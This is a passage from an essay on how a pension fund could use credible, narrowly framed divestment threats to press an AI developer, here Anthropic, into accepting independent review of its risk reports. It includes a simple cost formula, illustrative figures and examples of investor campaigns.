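5. Follow through. If the company complies, say so publicly and drop the threat.

A simple formula explains why each step matters. Let *c* be what the act would cost the company and *L* what it would lose if you carried out the threat. Let *p* be the chance, in the company's view, that you will carry it out if the company refuses, and *q* the chance that you will do so even if it complies. A company that weighs only these costs will comply if:

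*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

The table uses invented figures for an act that costs $20 million.

| Threat | *p* | *q* | *L* | Gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and credible | 60% | 0 | $100 million | $60 million |
| Empty | 10% | 0 | $100 million | $10 million |
| Attached to a vague demand | 60% | 50% | $100 million | $10 million |
| From someone easily replaced | 60% | 0 | $10 million | $6 million |

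Only the first threat works. Real companies may also refuse because they fear that conceding will invite more demands, which is another reason to make only one demand and stop when it is met.

### A pension fund with shares in Anthropic

A European pension fund that owned Anthropic shares would put little pressure on the company by voting or selling them, so its best leverage would come from Anthropic's need to raise more money to meet its spending commitments.

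The fund needs a request that Anthropic can easily meet and others can easily check. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in some circumstances. The fund could ask Anthropic to have an outside evaluator review the whole of the report that is due by the end of August 2027, and to let the evaluator publish without the company's approval. If the fund sets a deadline of 30 November for the review, anyone can see the next day whether it exists.

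The letter should say that if there is no review, the fund will sell its shares and buy no new Anthropic shares or bonds for two years. The trustees should approve this before sending it and publish their decision. If the fund tracks an index, the trustees must also arrange to leave Anthropic out. The Church's Pensions Board helped design an index that reduces or excludes holdings in companies with poor climate plans, so a fund can track an index without owning everything in it.

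The fund should look for allies in Europe first. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* examined 15 shareholder resolutions about AI at American companies up to March 2025. On average, 15 European fund managers supported 77 per cent of the resolutions and 20 American managers supported 30 per cent. BlackRock backed one, and Vanguard and State Street backed none. Voting for a report is much easier than refusing an investment, so the fund should get a specific commitment from each ally.

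Investors already make joint requests of this kind. In September 2026, 62 investors asked the chairs of Britain's largest listed companies to hold an advisory vote on their climate plans at least every three years, according to Professional Pensions' *LAPFF and CCLA-led investor group calls for shareholder vote on transition plans* (2026). Competition and securities laws can restrict investors who act together, so the allies should take legal advice. The Church's three bodies assessed companies jointly, but each decided separately whether to sell.

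Suppose Anthropic then wants to borrow $50 billion. If the fund alone refuses to lend $50 million, another lender will replace it. If allies who would have lent $10 billion also refuse, other lenders may fill the gap but charge slightly more interest. An extra tenth of a percentage point on the whole loan would cost Anthropic $50 million a year. If the review costs $10 million and Anthropic sees more than a one-in-five chance that the allies will act, it can expect to save money in the first year by agreeing to the review. It would not accept a delay that cost $1 billion in sales to avoid the same threat.

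Employees and evaluators can help the fund choose a useful request, but they should not give it confidential information that could move the share price. Insider-trading law might then stop the fund from carrying out its threat to sell. Once such information is lawfully public, the fund can use it.

If the deadline passes without a review, the fund should sell, explain why and say what would bring it back. The Church Commissioners did this when they said they would reconsider any oil company that met their criteria (Church of England, 2023). The fund could also keep a token holding so that it can still attend shareholder meetings, which the Church's investors could no longer do after selling.

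### When the threat fails

The New York City comptroller made several of these mistakes in a letter to Anthropic in October 2026. According to cash.ch's *Pensionskassen fordern Verschiebung von Anthropic-Börsengang*, the letter asked the company to suspend its share sale until it had solved broad problems such as safety and governance. These conditions were so broad that Anthropic could not have known when it had met them. The city's index funds were going to buy the shares anyway, and other investors could easily have replaced those funds.

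A company may also face a stronger threat from investors who want the opposite. City AM's *BP suffers shareholder revolt over climate U-turn at crunch AGM* describes how the investment firm Elliott Management took a stake of about 5 per cent in BP and pressed it to concentrate on oil and gas. An AI developer's other investors could likewise punish it more severely for a delay than the pension fund could for refusing one.

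A fund that can't find enough allies should not make the threat, because a company that has seen it bluff will take its next deadline less seriously. It can still sell to avoid taking part in the work, or focus on supporting a law. In July 2023, after the Church had decided to sell its oil holdings, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, told protesters that companies would keep extracting fossil fuels unless there was a strong disincentive, such as a carbon tax.
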